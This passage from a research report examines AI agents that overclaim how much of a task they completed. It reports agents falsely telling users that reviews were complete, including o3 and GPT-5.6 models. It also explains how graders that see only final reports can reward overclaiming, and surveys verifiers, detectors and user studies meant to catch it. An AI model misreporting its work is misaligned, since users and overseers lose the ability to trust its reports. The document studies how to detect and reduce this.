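| That a page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
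| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

Stating the limits helped a great deal in three of the four cases. Some of the clearer wordings also told the model what to do, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, so the improvement may not come from the added facts alone. In the case involving ID numbers, models kept presenting a document's number as a page's number even after the tool had labelled it. Jeffries concludes that software should reject the wrong kind of number rather than rely on a label.

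This limits what anyone can learn by comparing a report with the agent's record. Three verifier models accepted false answers in the first three categories in all 90 checks against the output that hid the limits, but rejected the same answers in all 90 checks when the limits were stated.

The verifiers also needed the right question. In a further test on false answers that agents had actually written, Jeffries varied both the evidence and the instruction:

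| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A verifier with the relevant factual knowledge still passed most false answers when it had to report only whether each answer was "supported". That request came from another program, but it had the same problem as "validate this".

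The experiment covers only one archive's tools, and its agents couldn't run a second search, which they could do in normal use. The café's assistant could still have the same problem. If its spreadsheet reader shows only the first sheet of a workbook and gives no sign of the others, the assistant may sincerely report that it checked the whole file.

### Why agents overclaim

The leading explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Suppose a grader sees only the final report and gives 1 point for a review that claims to be complete, 0.6 for one that admits a gap, and 0 for one it catches making a false claim. If the grader catches a false claim with probability c, overclaiming earns 1 − c points on average, which is more than admitting the gap earns whenever c is below 0.4. These numbers are invented, but a grader who never looks at the agent's record will catch very few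 false claims about which files the agent read.

There is some direct support for this. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that training tasks may have been so short that agents always did the work they reported. A model that had learned to do the work would then have behaved the same as one that had learned only to say it had, until they were given long, tedious jobs. The first explanation calls for graders that look at the record, and the second calls for longer training tasks. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between the two.

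Sycophancy seems a less likely cause, because the prompts expressed no opinion for the agents to agree with. But users generally hope to hear that a job is finished, and an agent could learn that without being told.

OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train it on impossible tasks and reward it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the remedy failed, because there was no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it for comparison. The reviews were also long rather than impossible, so the agents had no obstacle to report, such as a broken tool, and could have opened the next file.

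### Checking the report before the user sees it

Developers can also check the agent's reports without changing the agent. FaithDetector found about 87% of the unfaithful claims in its test. That rate is high enough for warning users, but not for guaranteeing that a report has no unfaithful claims.

A simple program may be better than a model at finding faults that can be defined exactly. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test with 24 files of evidence that the researchers had altered in four different ways, such as including an outdated snapshot. Two small OpenAI models accepted all 24. A rule-based program rejected all 24 and accepted all six unaltered files. The researchers had written its rules to catch those four alterations, so it wouldn't have the same advantage against a new kind of fault.

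Another approach is to tie each claim to the evidence for it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that required only that a number appear somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. In the café's case, the assistant might quote June's closing balance from the version of the file before the correction. The owner could find that figure, but only in the wrong version.

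Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own program also examines the words around each number to see which result the claim refers to. It certified 85 claims, and human reviewers agreed that 78 of them (92%) came from the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated, and reviewers judged that most of the others were traceable too. A model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced ones. The researchers recommend using both the program and the model, and sending uncertified claims to a person instead of treating them as false.

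Much of this checking would be unnecessary if software wrote the coverage line. OverclaimBench's test for touched files doesn't need a model's judgment, so the program that runs an agent could add "opened 175 of 221 files" to the report. For the café, it could list the formulas that the assistant recalculated. The model would still have to state its criteria and explain what the gaps mean for the loan. A count of opened files also can't show whether the agent understood them.

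Developers also have to avoid rewarding vagueness, because an assistant could make no false claims by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues propose testing whether a scoring method rates an accurate report above both an overstated report and an overly hedged report of the same work.

### Do readers act on stated limits?

People who use agents read the agents' reports. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), biologists consulted the agent's written account of its work 50 times and its code 31 times. But reading a report doesn't ensure that they will find its errors.

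*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to a test of a scope statement. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first, people worked with a long log of the agent's actions and missed small but important errors. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, though the basket contained only two.

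The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These are the differences from the original log, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect of the new display |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 0.65 lower |
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 higher, too small to be meaningful |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 higher |

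Stating the assumptions saved time but made people more confident in wrong answers. With only 12 participants, these estimates are very imprecise. If the increase in confidence holds up, it is the most serious evidence against scope statements, because a careful-looking report would make a missed fault more dangerous. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The good sample reply to the café owner, with its seats, totals and balances, would also seem reasonable to an owner who had no other way to judge it.

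Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) found a related problem in a larger experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Each person saw either no measure of uncertainty, a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

| Display | Effect compared with no uncertainty information |
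|---|---|
| One score for the answer | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each step | Less confidence in their own answers, and fewer outside checks |
| Shading on each word | More agreement with the model |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate, perhaps because the questions were so hard. The scores for each step are the most like a scope statement, since they show which parts of an answer are weaker. People who saw them did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves.

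A scope statement such as "I haven't seen the lender's rules" shows the owner where to look, which a score such as "72% certain" does not. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

General warnings do less. In a pre-registered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of AI lowered trust in it as a source of health advice but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. An owner who reads such a warning might distrust the sound part of a check as much as the weak part. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey, found that people disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred reminders to check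 the results. Many also wanted to know how to check them, which a report can explain with a line such as "Ask the bank how many months it wants."

Sometimes the reader of a report is another AI, which may respond differently from a human. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a Claude model that reviewed financial drafts after being told how often such drafts contained errors. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four. At 5%, where a full check would take 27 minutes and skipping it would lose an expected 30 minutes, it checked every line in 54% of reviews. The model acted on the error rate it was given, so a false rate would have misled it.

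### The expectation gap in auditing

Auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it the expectation gap, meaning that people who use company accounts expect more from an audit than auditors provide, especially in detecting fraud. Part of the gap comes from auditors, partly because the rules require less of them than people could reasonably expect, and partly because people think auditors fall short of the rules they have. Quick, who reviewed the research, notes that the profession has tended to blame the public for misunderstanding audits.

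The same two problems arise with AI assistants. If an owner expects an assistant to know a rule it has never seen, the owner has misunderstood the check, and a statement of its scope could help. The assistant is at fault when it falsely claims to have read everything, because an owner who believes that claim has understood the report correctly.

The profession responded in part by explaining more in the audit report. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), by Gold, Gronewold and Pott, tested this with German auditors and users of accounts. Everyone read a summary of a company's accounts, with either the auditor's opinion alone or a full report explaining what auditors and managers are responsible for. The researchers found strong evidence that auditors and users still disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities.

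More specific information hasn't closed the expectation gap either. In *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, Coram and Wang (2020) tested reports that name the issues the auditor considered most significant, and found that naming them had no effect on the gap among non-professional readers. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, writes of "the failure of that gap to close".

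In an experiment with 85 German bank directors, explaining who was responsible for what made no significant difference to their decisions, but a separate section warning that the company might not survive led to less favourable ones. This may not apply to every reader or scope statement, because the directors were professionals and the warning concerned something lenders worry about. It also gave bad news about the company, whereas most limits in a scope statement concern the check. The result still suggests that the café's assistant should write "The bank may reject this because it covers only 12 months" instead of listing the lender's rules among several unchecked items.

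These experiments mostly measured what people believed an audit was for. The café owner could misunderstand what an AI check involves but still call the bank because the reply suggested it, and that call would be enough to fix the forecast.

### Measuring what readers do next

To find out whether scope statements work, researchers would have to watch what people do after reading one. They could recruit people who are about to use a document of their own, check it thoroughly in private, and then send a report in which one item that matters for the person's purpose is missing from the check. Chance would decide which report each person gets:

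- the verdict alone
- the verdict with a general warning that AI makes mistakes
- the verdict with a true statement naming the unchecked item
- the verdict with a false claim that the check covered everything.

The researchers would mainly measure how many people look into the missing item before using the document. The item should be faulty for some people and sound for others, so that the researchers can also count needless work. They would tell participants the truth before anyone sent off a bad application. They should also repeat the exercise with the same people for several weeks, because people who act on a statement the first time may later start to skip it.

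Comparing the last report with the first would show how much harm an overclaim adds to a bare "looks good", and comparing the third with the first would show how often people act on a stated gap. By the earlier estimate, stating an assumption and proceeding was better than asking a question only if the owner noticed a wrong assumption more than about 93% of the time. If the measured rate is closer to 50%, an assistant should ask about the purpose more often. It could also put the gap into the verdict, where the owner can hardly miss it: "This is ready to send if the bank accepts 12 months."
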